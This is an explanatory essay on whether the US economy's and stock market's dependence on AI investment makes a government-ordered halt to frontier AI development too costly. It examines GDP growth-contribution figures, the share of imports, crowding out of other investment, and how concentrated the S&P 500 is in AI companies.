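# AI investment in the US economy and stock market as a barrier to halting frontier AI

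## What is the argument that AI spending makes a halt too costly?

On May 3, 2026, the American venture capitalist David Sacks wrote on X that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". He was defending the AI buildout, the investment in data centers and their equipment. By a simple calculation, the buildout accounts for much of recent US economic growth. A halt would be a government-enforced stop to developing more capable frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. If Sacks is right, a halt would cost so much that no US government would order one.

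Sacks was President Trump's top adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. In that job he led work on the administration's AI Action Plan, which called for faster AI development and rapid construction of infrastructure (Bove, *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, 2026). He has also invested in AI. His firm, Craft Ventures, moved to divest its stakes in Meta and xAI when he began advising the White House (Fortune, 2025), but Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) still described him as an AI investor in July.

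The May post was about capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Sacks wrote that AI had supplied 75 percent of US growth in the first quarter, and cited Morgan Stanley's estimate that AI capex would add about 2.5 points to growth in 2026 and more than 3 in 2027. *AI Spending Surge Could Add 3% To US GDP* (Suresh, 2026) reported that the bank had just raised its capex forecast for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to $805 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027. The bank classes these five as hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, which pay for most of the buildout. Sacks thought even these numbers were too low because they leave out startups and the software that the data centers, which he called "token factories", produce. His 75 percent figure matches the share of the quarter's 2 percent growth that came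 from equipment, software and research, which contributed 1.52 points. Goldman Sachs economists have since found that much less AI capex reaches measured GDP than most published estimates imply (Advisor Perspectives, 2026).

Sacks had made a milder version of the claim while still in office. In November 2025 he wrote that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth, that a reversal would risk recession, and that the country could not afford to go backwards. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had suggested a federal "backstop" for AI infrastructure, then withdrawn the word. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* presents the two statements together as groundwork for a rescue. According to Jain's *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts*, Sacks denied this within a day and said no bailout was needed. The suspicion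 is understandable, though, because if the economy cannot do without the AI industry, that is as much a reason to rescue AI companies as a reason not to restrain them.

Some people who want AI to slow down reason the same way. In September 2026 a reader of the columnist Matthew Yglesias wrote to him that only an international agreement could avoid a dangerous race, then asked whether a slowdown would burst the AI bubble, sink the economy and so force politicians to keep racing. Sacks treats the cost as a reason not to stop, whereas this reader feared it would prevent a slowdown.

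### The premises, and what would test them

Spelled out, the argument has five premises.

1. *US growth depends on AI investment.* The quick check is the contribution to growth, the part of measured GDP growth that arithmetic assigns to one category of spending. Sacks used a figure of this kind. The better test is the counterfactual effect: the difference between actual GDP and what GDP would have been without the buildout. Estimating it means finding out how much of the equipment came from abroad, and what the same workers, money and electricity would otherwise have produced.
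2. *Share prices, and the savings households keep in shares, depend on AI companies.* Adding up the market value of companies with some AI business is too crude a test, because Amazon would still run a shop after a halt and Microsoft would still sell office software. The useful evidence is how much of each share price rests on expected AI profits, who owns the shares, and how far households change their spending when their wealth changes (the wealth effect).
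3. *Debt would spread the losses.* Here the evidence lies in the loans themselves: who made them, what secures them, whether the borrower has any other income, and whether the lender is also working with borrowed money.
4. *A halt would remove the spending and the value.* This depends on what exactly the government bans. Market reactions to real restrictions are some guide, and the sell-off of November 2026, after US voters backed limits on data centers, is the nearest case so far.
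5. *Governments will not knowingly cause such losses.* Only the historical record can test this one. It has to include cases where a government wanted a policy, saw markets fall, and then either held on or gave way.

The conclusion is that a halt is no longer achievable. Even if all the economic premises are correct, they show only that a halt would be expensive. The inference that it is impossible depends entirely on the claim about how governments behave.

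A refusal to halt AI is weak evidence of markets' power over governments when the reasons given for it are not about markets. Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026, but the reason he gave reporters was the race with China, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks safe development is possible. Someone who holds those views would oppose a halt even if it had no economic cost.

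The most direct objection has been to the growth premise. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, called the reasoning "partial equilibrium thinking" because people subtract data center construction from GDP growth and assume that nothing else in the economy would change. In his view, the resources that now go into AI would not otherwise sit idle. He also suspects that this reasoning explains why the Trump administration chose to present itself as the industry's greatest friend. If he is right, that is some evidence that the argument sways governments, whether or not it is sound. His objection is stronger over several years than over several months. Electricians can move to other building sites fairly soon, but a half-built data center has few other uses, and a factory set up to make AI chips cannot switch products within a quarter.

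### Where a dollar of the buildout goes

The premises about growth, shares and debt concern different stages of the same flow of money. The flow starts with an investor, which may be a hyperscaler spending its own profit from advertising or cloud services, or with a lender who expects to be repaid. For years the largest technology companies paid for AI infrastructure mainly out of their own revenue. West (2026) warned the Senate Banking Committee in June that the buildout increasingly relies on complex and opaque financial instruments.

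Hyperscalers spend the money on chips and buildings. Nvidia is the leading supplier of AI chips. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, it took in $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Hyperscalers paid $60.1 billion of the data center revenue, and smaller AI cloud companies, industry and other businesses paid the remaining $47.5 billion, according to the summary of the company's filing in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). About 25 cents of each dollar of sales covered the cost of the products, and about 56 cents was profit. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion, or 24 cents per dollar of sales, to shareholders through dividends and buybacks. Losing a dollar of chip orders would therefore hurt shareholders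 much more than it would hurt US payrolls.

The quarter's sales also don't include Nvidia's commitments to buy from its own suppliers, which rose to $390 billion from $279 billion. A sudden halt would leave Nvidia committed to these purchases after its customers stopped ordering.

Construction spending is different because more of it goes to wages. The American Edge Project, a pro-technology advocacy group that Bove cites, counted nearly 2,800 US data centers announced or under construction and expected them to create about 4.7 million temporary jobs and nearly 700,000 permanent ones. The group has an incentive to overcount, but even by its figures most of the jobs are temporary and end when construction finishes, with or without a halt.

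The dollar has to come back as revenue to complete the circuit. People and businesses pay for AI services, the AI developers pay the cloud companies for computing power, and the cloud companies repay their lenders and reward their shareholders. This is the weakest part of the circuit. The consulting firm Bain estimated that building $500 billion worth of data centers a year would require $2 trillion in annual revenue, and that the industry would probably fall $800 billion short, according to *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper from March, describes companies investing trillions of dollars on the basis of tens of billions in revenue. AI revenue is growing, so both comparisons will soon be out of date. But as long as a gap remains, new money from investors has to fill it, and some of that money comes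 from inside the circuit, as when a chipmaker invests in an AI developer that then buys its chips. Investors supply the money because they expect much larger revenues later. A halt could end that expectation, but a run of disappointing sales could also end it and cause the same losses without any government action.

### Three kinds of halt

"Stopping AI" can mean at least three policies, and they break the circuit in different places.

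A frontier training halt is a ban on training models beyond a set capability or computing level. Existing models would keep running, so inference (running a trained model to serve users) would still bring in revenue and keep chips busy. The losses would come from cancelled training runs and lower expectations for future models, and their size would depend partly on the threshold the government chose. Regulators could set it in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, a count of the arithmetic used to train a model. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* describes a proposed safety threshold of about one-hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs used for leading models. A training ban at that level would affect many developers far from the frontier, while a ban set just above today's leading models would affect only their successors.

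The cost of a halt also depends on how much of AI's value is still to come from new models. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor (2026), modelled a two-year pause on frontier development. Under his middle assumption about AI's importance to the economy, the S&P 500 immediately falls 22 percent if most of the near-term value lies in deploying and refining existing models, and 31 percent if the next big gains require new capabilities. The exact percentages rest on assumptions that McCluskey calls fairly arbitrary, so the gap between them is more useful, since it comes from changing a single assumption about training.

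A data center moratorium is a ban or pause on building new data centers, whatever they are used for. *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders called for one in December 2025. A moratorium would directly reduce construction and, before long, chip orders, which is the spending that shows up in GDP. But AI companies could still train better models in the data centers they already have, and the owners of those data centers might even profit because capacity would be scarcer. A moratorium could therefore have much of the economic cost of halting frontier AI while allowing a good part of its development to continue.

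The argument that a halt would cost too much is most convincing for a full shutdown, which would stop both the training and the running of advanced models. Revenue from AI customers would end, and any loan that depends on that revenue would lose its source of repayment.

Sacks's post shifts between these policies. Its evidence is capex, which a moratorium would reduce first, but its conclusion is about "stopping progress", which is closer to a training halt. The two are connected, because companies build partly to train better models, but Sacks assumes an answer to the empirical question of how closely.

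A slowdown is different from a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down but specified that this did not mean halting model training. Sacks responded that month that the companies could slow down voluntarily, without asking for a government approval regime in return, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. So his objection is at least partly to government control, which the economic argument does not address.

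### Falling shares, recession and financial crisis

People who make the argument often treat a market crash and an economic collapse as the same event. A correction is a fall in a share index of more than 10 percent from its recent peak. A recession is a broad decline in output, income and employment that lasts more than a few months. A financial crisis is a breakdown of lending, with defaults, forced sales or runs on institutions. Each can help cause the others but does not necessarily do so.

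In a recent example from China, an index of AI and technology shares fell 40 percent in 2026 while Chinese AI companies were gaining a larger share of the world market, the economist Dean Baker notes in *After the AI Bubble Crashes* (2026). A comparable fall in the United States would matter far more. The shares in the Chinese index had been worth only $1.2 trillion in total, while Baker puts the value of AI-related companies at well over $25 trillion. He also recalls that after the internet bubble of the 1990s, the technology-heavy NASDAQ lost almost 80 percent and the S&P 500 about half. The recession that accompanied that fall, in 2001, was mild, and the banking system did not collapse.

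Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, has estimated how a fall in share prices would affect the rest of the economy. By the standard estimate, households cut their spending by about 2 cents for every dollar of share wealth they lose. A loss of $10 trillion would therefore reduce consumption by around $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of GDP. Bivens considers that a heavy drag, but probably not enough by itself to push a healthy economy into recession. Baker estimates that a return to the historic average ratio of prices to earnings would wipe out about $40 trillion. At the same 2 cents per dollar, spending would fall by $800 billion, or about 2.6 percent of GDP, and a recession then looks likely even without counting the lost investment.

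Whether a recession would become a financial crisis depends more on debt than on share prices. Half of the wealth lost in 2008 was housing wealth, which Bivens says affects spending at least twice as strongly as shares do, and the housing boom rested on extremely fragile financing. He does not think the AI boom has produced anything as fragile. West, however, testified that financing for the buildout is becoming riskier and less transparent. This disagreement matters for the claim about governments because politicians live through market corrections fairly often without changing course. Even if they refused to risk a breakdown of lending, they might still risk a correction.

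### Why people who want the option of a halt care

Someone can want a halt to remain possible without wanting one now. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI labs asked the US government to build the means to pace AI development, and Semafor reported that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the petition. Amodei opposes a pause but thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. People who share that worry but doubt that a slowdown will be enough see a halt as the fallback.

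If the argument from cost is correct, people who count on a halt as a fallback no longer have one, and they would do better to work on safeguards that function while development continues. If it is correct only for a full shutdown, they should press for a carefully defined halt to training and avoid broader bans. If it is wrong, believing it can still do damage, because legislators who are sure that a halt is unthinkable have no reason to write the law for one or to ask banks and regulators how they would cope. A government that had to stop frontier AI in an emergency would then be unprepared, and the losses would probably be larger as a result.

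## How much of US economic growth comes from AI investment?

Sacks's figure of 75 percent is a contribution to growth, and what it means depends on how statisticians add up gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a given period. In the United States this is the job of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), a government agency. BEA gets to the total mainly by adding up purchases:

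GDP = consumer spending + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Investment includes data centers and servers, along with factories, houses, software, research and development, and any increase in inventories (the goods companies hold in stock). GDP subtracts imports because its other components include everything Americans buy, wherever it comes from. If a cloud company buys $3 million worth of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both go up by $3 million, and GDP stays the same. The subtraction only cancels the foreign production already counted as investment. If the company then pays US electricians $200,000 to install the servers, GDP goes up by $200,000.

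BEA adjusts GDP for inflation and reports its growth at an annual rate, which is how much GDP would grow over a full year if the quarter's pace continued. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives an annual rate of 3.4 percent, although output rose only 0.8 percent from the previous quarter. Wolfers (2026), in *Unpacking a Datapalooza*, compares the annual rate to a car's speed, since someone who drives at 60 miles per hour for 15 minutes does not cover 60 miles.

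A spending category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. Consumer spending is about two-thirds of GDP, so when it grows by 3 percent, it adds 2 percentage points to GDP growth. A category that makes up 4 percent of GDP would have to grow by 50 percent to add as much. A category's share of growth is its contribution divided by total growth. Most of the striking numbers about AI come from this division, because total growth is sometimes close to zero, which makes the share very large.

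### How 4 percent of GDP became 92 percent of growth

The best-known of these estimates comes from Harvard economist Jason Furman. In September 2025 he calculated that information processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of US GDP in the first half of that year but 92 percent of its growth, and that without them the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*).

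Round numbers consistent with Furman's show how this can happen. Suppose that GDP grows 1.25 percent and that the technology category, which makes up 4 percent of GDP, grows just under 29 percent. The category then contributes about 1.15 percentage points, or 92 percent of GDP growth. The other 96 percent of the economy hardly grows and adds the remaining 0.1 point.

The 92 percent figure reflects the weakness of the rest of the economy at least as much as the strength of AI investment. If total growth had been 3.1 percent, the average since 1947 according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the same 1.15 points from technology spending would have been 37 percent of growth. If the rest of the economy had shrunk slightly, leaving total growth at 0.5 percent, they would have been 230 percent.

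The first half of 2025 was also an unusual period to measure because companies rushed to import goods before President Trump's tariffs took effect and then cut back. In BEA's *2025Q3 (Initial Estimate) Comparisons* (2025), imports subtracted 4.70 percentage points from growth in the first quarter and added 5.03 in the second. BEA has since revised growth in those quarters to 0.1 percent and 4 percent, according to a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Their average, about 2 percent, is higher than the total implied by Furman's numbers, so the same contribution from technology would now be a smaller share of growth.

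Furman did not present the calculation as a counterfactual, though many people have since used it as one. He warned that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably be lower and other sectors would have grown more. He thought this extra growth might, very roughly, offset half of what the boom had added. In the example above, the net loss from removing the boom would then be about 0.6 point.

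The 92 percent figure also doesn't account for where the equipment came from. BEA publishes a series that excludes final sales of computers, which it calculates by subtracting imported computers from computer purchases. Just before Furman posted his figure, *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product* (2025), on the St. Louis Fed's data service FRED, showed that the rest of GDP contributed −0.28 percentage point to growth in the first quarter and 3.56 points in the second, an average of about 1.6 points. The series includes software, so it isn't directly comparable with Furman's 0.1 percent, but the large gap shows that the case that growth depends on AI investment is much weaker once imported hardware is subtracted.

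Other estimates from the same months seem to conflict mostly because they measure different things. Renaissance Macro Research found that the data center buildout had added more dollars to GDP growth in 2025 than consumer spending had, for the first time. This compares how much each kind of spending increased. Americans were still spending vastly more on consumption than on data centers, but consumption was growing slowly. Lichtenberg also reported that Lisa Shalett of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management cited an estimate that data center spending was adding roughly one percentage point to annual growth.

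Panday and Gruenwald, writing for the financial research company S&P Global, attributed 80 percent of growth in final private domestic demand in the first half of 2025 to data centers and related high-tech spending. This measure of demand excludes trade, so the 80 percent figure does not subtract imports. They also estimated that GDP in the second quarter was about 0.5 percentage point larger than it would have been if spending on data centers, power construction, information processing equipment, software and research had followed its 2011 to 2022 trend. The second estimate is a better guide to how much growth depends on this spending because it excludes the growth in computers and software that would have happened anyway. But it does not account for what the same workers and money would have produced elsewhere.

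For 2025 as a whole, the official numbers are smaller than the first-half headlines suggested. Information processing equipment contributed 0.37 point to growth, up from 0.09 in 2024, according to data from February 2026 in FRED's *Contributions to Percent Change in Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026). Of that, 0.08 point came from equipment other than computers, according to FRED's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product* (2026), and the remaining 0.29 or so came from computers. These figures exclude software, but they also don't subtract imports. Annual figures compare one year's average with the previous year's, so a single rush of orders affects them much less.

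The last quarter of 2025 is a good reason to distrust percentages of growth. BEA (2026) put that quarter's growth at 0.7 percent in March. Advisor Perspectives' *An Inside Look at the Q1 2026 GDP Third Estimate* later reported 0.5 percent, and the figure is now 0.2 percent. These revisions alone would have raised the share of a category that contributed a steady 0.35 percentage points from 50 percent of growth to 175 percent.

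### Does Sacks's 75 percent hold up?

Sacks's arithmetic was correct for the data he had in May, which showed equipment, software and research contributing 1.52 points of the quarter's 2 percent growth, or 76 percent. The third estimate put first-quarter growth at 2.1 percent, and the annual revision in September raised it to 2.5 percent, according to BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). If the 1.52 points had not changed, the share would now be 61 percent. This is only a rough correction, because the revision may well have changed them too.

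The definition is a bigger problem than the revision. Research includes drug companies' laboratories, and software includes payroll programs that businesses would buy even without an AI boom. Like Furman's 92 percent, the figure also does not subtract imports. If, for illustration, half of the 1.52 points came from computers and 90 percent of those computers were imported, American production would account for about 0.84 point, or a third of the quarter's growth, and some of that would have nothing to do with AI.

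Sacks's number was a defensible measure of how much one broad group of purchases had grown, but it gives little support to his conclusion that stopping AI would be like halting the economy.

### The boom of mid-2026

AI investment has accelerated since then. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), released on November 25, put third-quarter growth at 4.3 percent, up from 2.2 percent in the second quarter. BEA's first estimate for the third quarter had been 3.4 percent. Brown attributed the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by the buildout and software.

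In the first estimate for the third quarter, investment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in information processing equipment, 9.6 percent in software, and 7.5 percent in research and development, according to Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*. In the revised estimate, investment grew at 21.8 percent in equipment of all kinds and 13.6 percent in intellectual property products, the category that contains software and research. Software supplied about 65 percent of the increase in intellectual property investment. The revised figures come from a Chinese-language report on the release, 牛 (2026), in *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*.

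Some of the improvement in software investment comes from revised price estimates. IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) reported that software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment, mainly because of new producer-price data. When BEA lowers its estimate of software prices, the same dollars count as more software. BEA also raised its estimate of overall growth by 0.6 point in current dollars and 0.9 point after inflation, so about a third of the after-inflation upgrade came from lower measured inflation.

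Imports also grew rapidly. According to 牛, net exports took 3.21 points off third-quarter growth, about 2.6 of them because of imports. Without trade, the sum would have been about 7.5 points. The report linked the import bill to the AI supply chain. AI chips and memory chips come largely from Asia, and suppliers assemble many of the servers in Asia and Mexico.

James Hamilton, an economist who co-writes the blog Econbrowser, had also concluded from the October data that AI investment was making a big gross contribution to growth but a more modest net one. He found that the main change from the second quarter was in inventories. Companies can't keep adding to inventories at a rising rate for long, so some of the quarter's strength probably won't last.

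His co-author Menzie Chinn estimated this offset in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). He found that investment in computers and software added about as much to GDP as imports of computers, computer parts and semiconductors subtracted from it.

The buildout may still have contributed to growth. Chinn's investment figure leaves out data center and power station construction, where most of the work is domestic, and some imported chips go into cars and appliances. Chinn also cautions that the short-run effect on the economy depends on multipliers, the extra output that results when people who receive each dollar of spending spend it in turn. The multiplier on imported hardware may be small because the United States makes few substitutes. If orders for foreign servers stopped, orders for American ones would not rise to match, but little American production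 would stop either. Chinn thinks the multiplier may be larger for data center and power station construction.

### What is left after imports

In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, published in November, Furman (2026) returned to the question with a calculation based on spending levels. By then the United States was spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centers, computers and communications equipment. Some of this spending would have happened without AI, so Furman counted only the amount above the 2015 to 2022 trend. He assumed that 75 percent of this excess was imported, an average of about 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communications equipment and 10 percent for construction.

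| | Share of GDP | Approximate dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| All spending on data centers, computers and communications equipment | 2.5% | $840 billion |
| The part above the 2015–2022 trend | 1.3% | $440 billion |
| Imports (75 percent of that part) | 1.0% | $330 billion |
| US production | 0.3% | $110 billion |

The remaining 0.3 percent of GDP is a level, which people often mistakenly compare directly with growth rates. It built up over a little over two years, starting when spending rose above trend in mid-2024, so it added about 0.15 point of growth a year. The Morgan Stanley estimate that Sacks cited was 2.5 points in 2026 alone.

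The result depends heavily on the import share. If only 60 percent of the above-trend spending went abroad, the part produced in the US would equal about 0.5 percent of GDP, and at 90 percent it would equal 0.13 percent. Based on the trade data, Furman thinks the share is above 75 percent. None of these values is close to the headline figures. In a simulation with the Federal Reserve's economic model, he also found an effect on GDP of about 0.3 percent.

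The calculation excludes software and research, much of which Americans produce. It also excludes any productivity gains from using AI, which Furman believes have begun but are still small and debatable. Finally, it excludes what households spend because their shares have gone up, which he considers more important than the buildout itself. Still, I expect any careful estimate of how much data center spending is supporting US production to be closer to Furman's 0.3 percent than to Sacks's 75 percent.

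### How economists separate AI from other computers

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has no category for AI. Data center buildings have their own line in the construction figures, but servers fall under "computers and peripheral equipment" along with office laptops and printers. Anyone who wants a figure for AI has to estimate how much of that category is for data centers.

Furman's use of a trend follows a method from staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025) fitted a line through business spending on computers from 2015 to 2022 and extended it to the present. They counted all spending above the line as data center equipment, then added spending on data center buildings, which rose from about $10 billion in 2021 to an annual rate of about $40 billion in the first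 half of 2025. Fitting the line to data ending in 2021 or 2023 instead gave similar lines.

They then checked the result against a separate construction industry database of individual projects. They spread each data center project's planned cost, including equipment, over its expected construction period, and allowed for the roughly one-third of plans that developers abandon. The total came close to the figure from the national accounts. Their average forecast for the second quarter of 2026 was an annual rate of $370 billion. Furman's figure for above-trend spending in the following quarter works out to about $440 billion, but it includes communications equipment, so the two are reasonably consistent.

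Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, also uses the 2015–2022 trend but applies it to computer spending as a share of GDP. It adds its own estimate of spending on networking equipment, because BEA's communications category mixes data center switches with ordinary telecom gear. The revenue of Arista, a maker of network switches, and its 19 percent share of the world market for data center Ethernet switches imply a world market of about $36 billion a year in late 2025. Epoch AI assigns 70 percent of that to the United States and adds a type of Nvidia networking equipment that the Ethernet figures exclude. It also found that computer spending since mid-2023 had risen closely in line with net imports of AI chips and Nvidia's sales to US customers, which supports the method and is further evidence that the hardware comes from abroad.

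Both methods depend on a guess about what ordinary computer spending would have been. If companies have put off replacing laptops to pay for AI, the trend overstates ordinary spending and the methods undercount AI. A burst of laptop purchases would make them overcount it.

It is harder to decide how much software to count. Brandsaas and colleagues left it out because its recent growth probably reflects AI developments beyond the software that runs data centers. That makes sense for measuring data centers, but it excludes spending on software, much of which is produced domestically. Including all software would count too much, since much of it has little to do with AI. How much software to include probably affects the estimate more than any detail of the trend line, especially after a quarter in which software drove so much of the revision.

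Rising prices are another complication. Epoch AI's figures are in current dollars, and it notes that computer investment grows faster after adjusting for improvements in chips and servers. That was the normal pattern for decades, but it has reversed. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker 2026) reports that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Some of the extra capex now goes toward higher chip prices, which do not add to real investment.

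### What the buildout displaces

Crowding out happens when one kind of spending uses up workers, materials or credit that other projects would have used. Furman cited it as his reason for not reading his 92 percent figure as a counterfactual, and by late 2026 there was a good deal of evidence that it was happening.

Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, according to Furman. Over the past year, after adjusting for costs, nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell by 13 percent. Factory construction fell by 22 percent, and office and warehouse construction each fell by 13 percent. Power construction rose by 6 percent, and some of it probably serves data centers. Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter, its sixth decline in seven quarters.

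One way the buildout could contribute to these declines is by raising interest rates. Companies that borrow for data centers compete with other borrowers, and the Federal Reserve keeps rates higher when demand threatens to push up inflation. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, wrote that data center investment had squeezed out home building. The interest rate on 10-year government bonds rose by about one percentage point over the year, and Baker reports that most observers attribute the rise mainly to AI spending. He isn't sure they are right, because investors may expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rate higher. Mortgage rates also rose by more than a point, but mostly in the two months before he wrote. Housing had been declining for much longer, so the recent jump can't fully explain the decline.

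Baker thinks competition for workers and equipment now matters more than interest rates. Businesses in several parts of the country report that they can't find construction workers, though he notes that deportations have made the shortage worse. Businesses that want computers for purposes other than AI also have to pay higher prices. Real spending on other types of equipment has barely risen in two years.

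Some of the decline has causes other than crowding out. Factory construction had surged around the time of two large subsidy laws, the CHIPS and Science Act and the Inflation Reduction Act, and would probably have fallen somewhat from that peak anyway. Panday and Gruenwald also found in 2025 that construction other than data centers had been essentially flat since 2021, when the buildout was still too small to explain it.

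Even partial crowding out would matter, because the AI buildout has added little US production. Furman's arithmetic puts the amount at 0.3 percent of GDP after subtracting imports, less than half the 0.7 percent of GDP by which other private investment has fallen. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because some of the lost investment would also have gone to imports, but building houses, offices and warehouses is mostly domestic work. If the buildout caused half of the decline, it may have displaced about as much US production as it created.

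## How much do share prices and household savings depend on AI companies?

Even if the AI buildout adds little to US production, it has made shareholders much richer, and a halt could take some of that wealth away. Many of the people who lost money would be people who never chose to invest in AI, because so much of the country's retirement savings is in funds that track share indexes.

The best-known index, the S&P 500, covers about 500 large US companies and weights each by its market value, which is the share price times the number of shares the public can trade. Suppose the companies in the index are worth 100 in total, and one of them is worth 8, or 8 percent. If its share price rises by half while all other prices stay the same, it is worth 12 out of a total of 104, and its weight rises to 11.5 percent. An index fund, which holds every company in proportion to its weight, doesn't have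 to buy more of the company's shares to match the new weight, because the shares it already owns have become a larger part of the fund. At that weight, 11.5 cents of each new dollar that savers put into the fund buys that company's shares.

Most workers who own index funds hold them through a 401(k), a retirement account set up by an employer. *The AI boom helped lift retirement accounts* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that roughly two-thirds of 401(k) savers at Fidelity, a large investment company, keep their whole balance in a target-date fund. These funds hold shares and bonds and shift toward bonds as the saver nears retirement. Few savers react to the market. In the third quarter of 2026, about 96 percent of Fidelity's participants kept their savings rate the same or raised it, so their money kept flowing to the largest companies.

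### How large is the AI share of the market?

The answer depends on which companies an analyst counts. *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026) uses a list by Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan with 29 companies directly involved in AI, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. Goldman Sachs counts companies connected to AI infrastructure, such as chipmakers and hyperscalers, according to *如何回避AI？* (赵), a Chinese report on a Bloomberg story. Other analysts count only the largest companies, whatever they do, or measure how much of the market's growth since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 came from a few of them. Bloomberg took the second approach in a November 2026 analysis, which 凤凰网's *32万亿美元真相* (2026) summarizes in Chinese.

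| Companies counted | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 41 AI-related companies | 49% of the S&P 500 | Bianco |
| AI infrastructure companies | about 40% of the S&P 500 | 赵 |
| Ten largest companies | 39% of the S&P 500 | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Five largest companies | 29% of the S&P 500 | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Nvidia, before most of its autumn fall | about 8% of the S&P 500 | 凤凰网 |
| Ten AI-related companies | over half of the nearly $32 trillion the S&P 500 gained after ChatGPT's launch | 凤凰网 |
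| Seven companies | about two-fifths of the gain in all US public companies since ChatGPT's launch | Furman |

Bianco's figure is higher than Goldman's partly because his list is broader, including utilities that may sell power to data centers but also sell it to homes. The figure for the ten largest companies is close to Goldman's, but mostly by coincidence, because those ten are selected by size and Goldman's companies are selected by line of business.

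The seven companies' share of the market's gains is also larger than their share of its value. In Furman's data, they more than tripled in value while the rest of the market rose by about half. If they accounted for two-fifths of the gains, they must have grown from about one-seventh of the market to about a quarter.

Nvidia's weight in the S&P 500 has changed quickly. Its shares ended November about 36 percent below their October record, while the index had fallen much less, so Nvidia probably made up between 5 and 6 percent of the index by then.

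Buying foreign shares only partly reduces this concentration. *AI Exposure Is a Total Portfolio Question*, from NCPERS, an association of US public pension funds, estimates that 48 percent of a broad US index is linked to AI under a moderate definition, compared with 37 percent of a world index.

Concentration matters more when companies' shares move together. On November 23, Nvidia's shares jumped 31 percent and the S&P 500 rose 4.7 percent. Nvidia made up about 5 percent of the index, so its jump accounts for only about 1.5 points of that rise, and other companies account for the rest. However, Bianco found that over the past year AI shares and the rest of the index had shown a slight tendency to move in opposite directions. That is some evidence against assuming that a halt would lower all share prices equally. But he measured this before the autumn sell-off, and shares that move separately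 in normal times often fall together in a panic.

### How much of that value rests on AI?

Bianco's 49 percent counts all of Amazon and Microsoft, including the businesses that would survive a halt. Nvidia, by contrast, got 93 percent of its latest quarterly revenue from data centers. A share price doesn't show how much profit investors expect from each business, so any estimate of how much of it depends on AI is rough.

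By Furman's figures, the stock market would be worth about an eighth less if the seven companies in his comparison had only kept pace with the others. This is one estimate of how much AI has added to share prices. It leaves out the AI gains of all other companies, but it also attributes to AI all of the seven companies' extra gains, including those from selling more advertising.

Another way to estimate the S&P 500's dependence on AI is to guess how much of each company's value comes from AI. If AI accounts for 90 percent of Nvidia's value and a third of the value of the other 40 companies on Bianco's list, then about 21 percent of the index's value depends on AI. If it accounts for half of the other companies' value, the figure is 28 percent. These inputs are only illustrative, but any plausible inputs give a figure well below the list's full 49 percent share of the index, because companies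 with large non-AI businesses make up much of the list's value.

*AI and the elephant in the room*, by the British asset manager M&G, describes a milder shock than a full shutdown. In its scenario, AI revenue grows half as fast as analysts expect, which lowers earnings expectations by 10 to 25 percent. A halt to frontier training might have a similar effect at first, since companies could keep selling their existing models. Share prices could fall further than earnings expectations if investors also paid less for each dollar of earnings.

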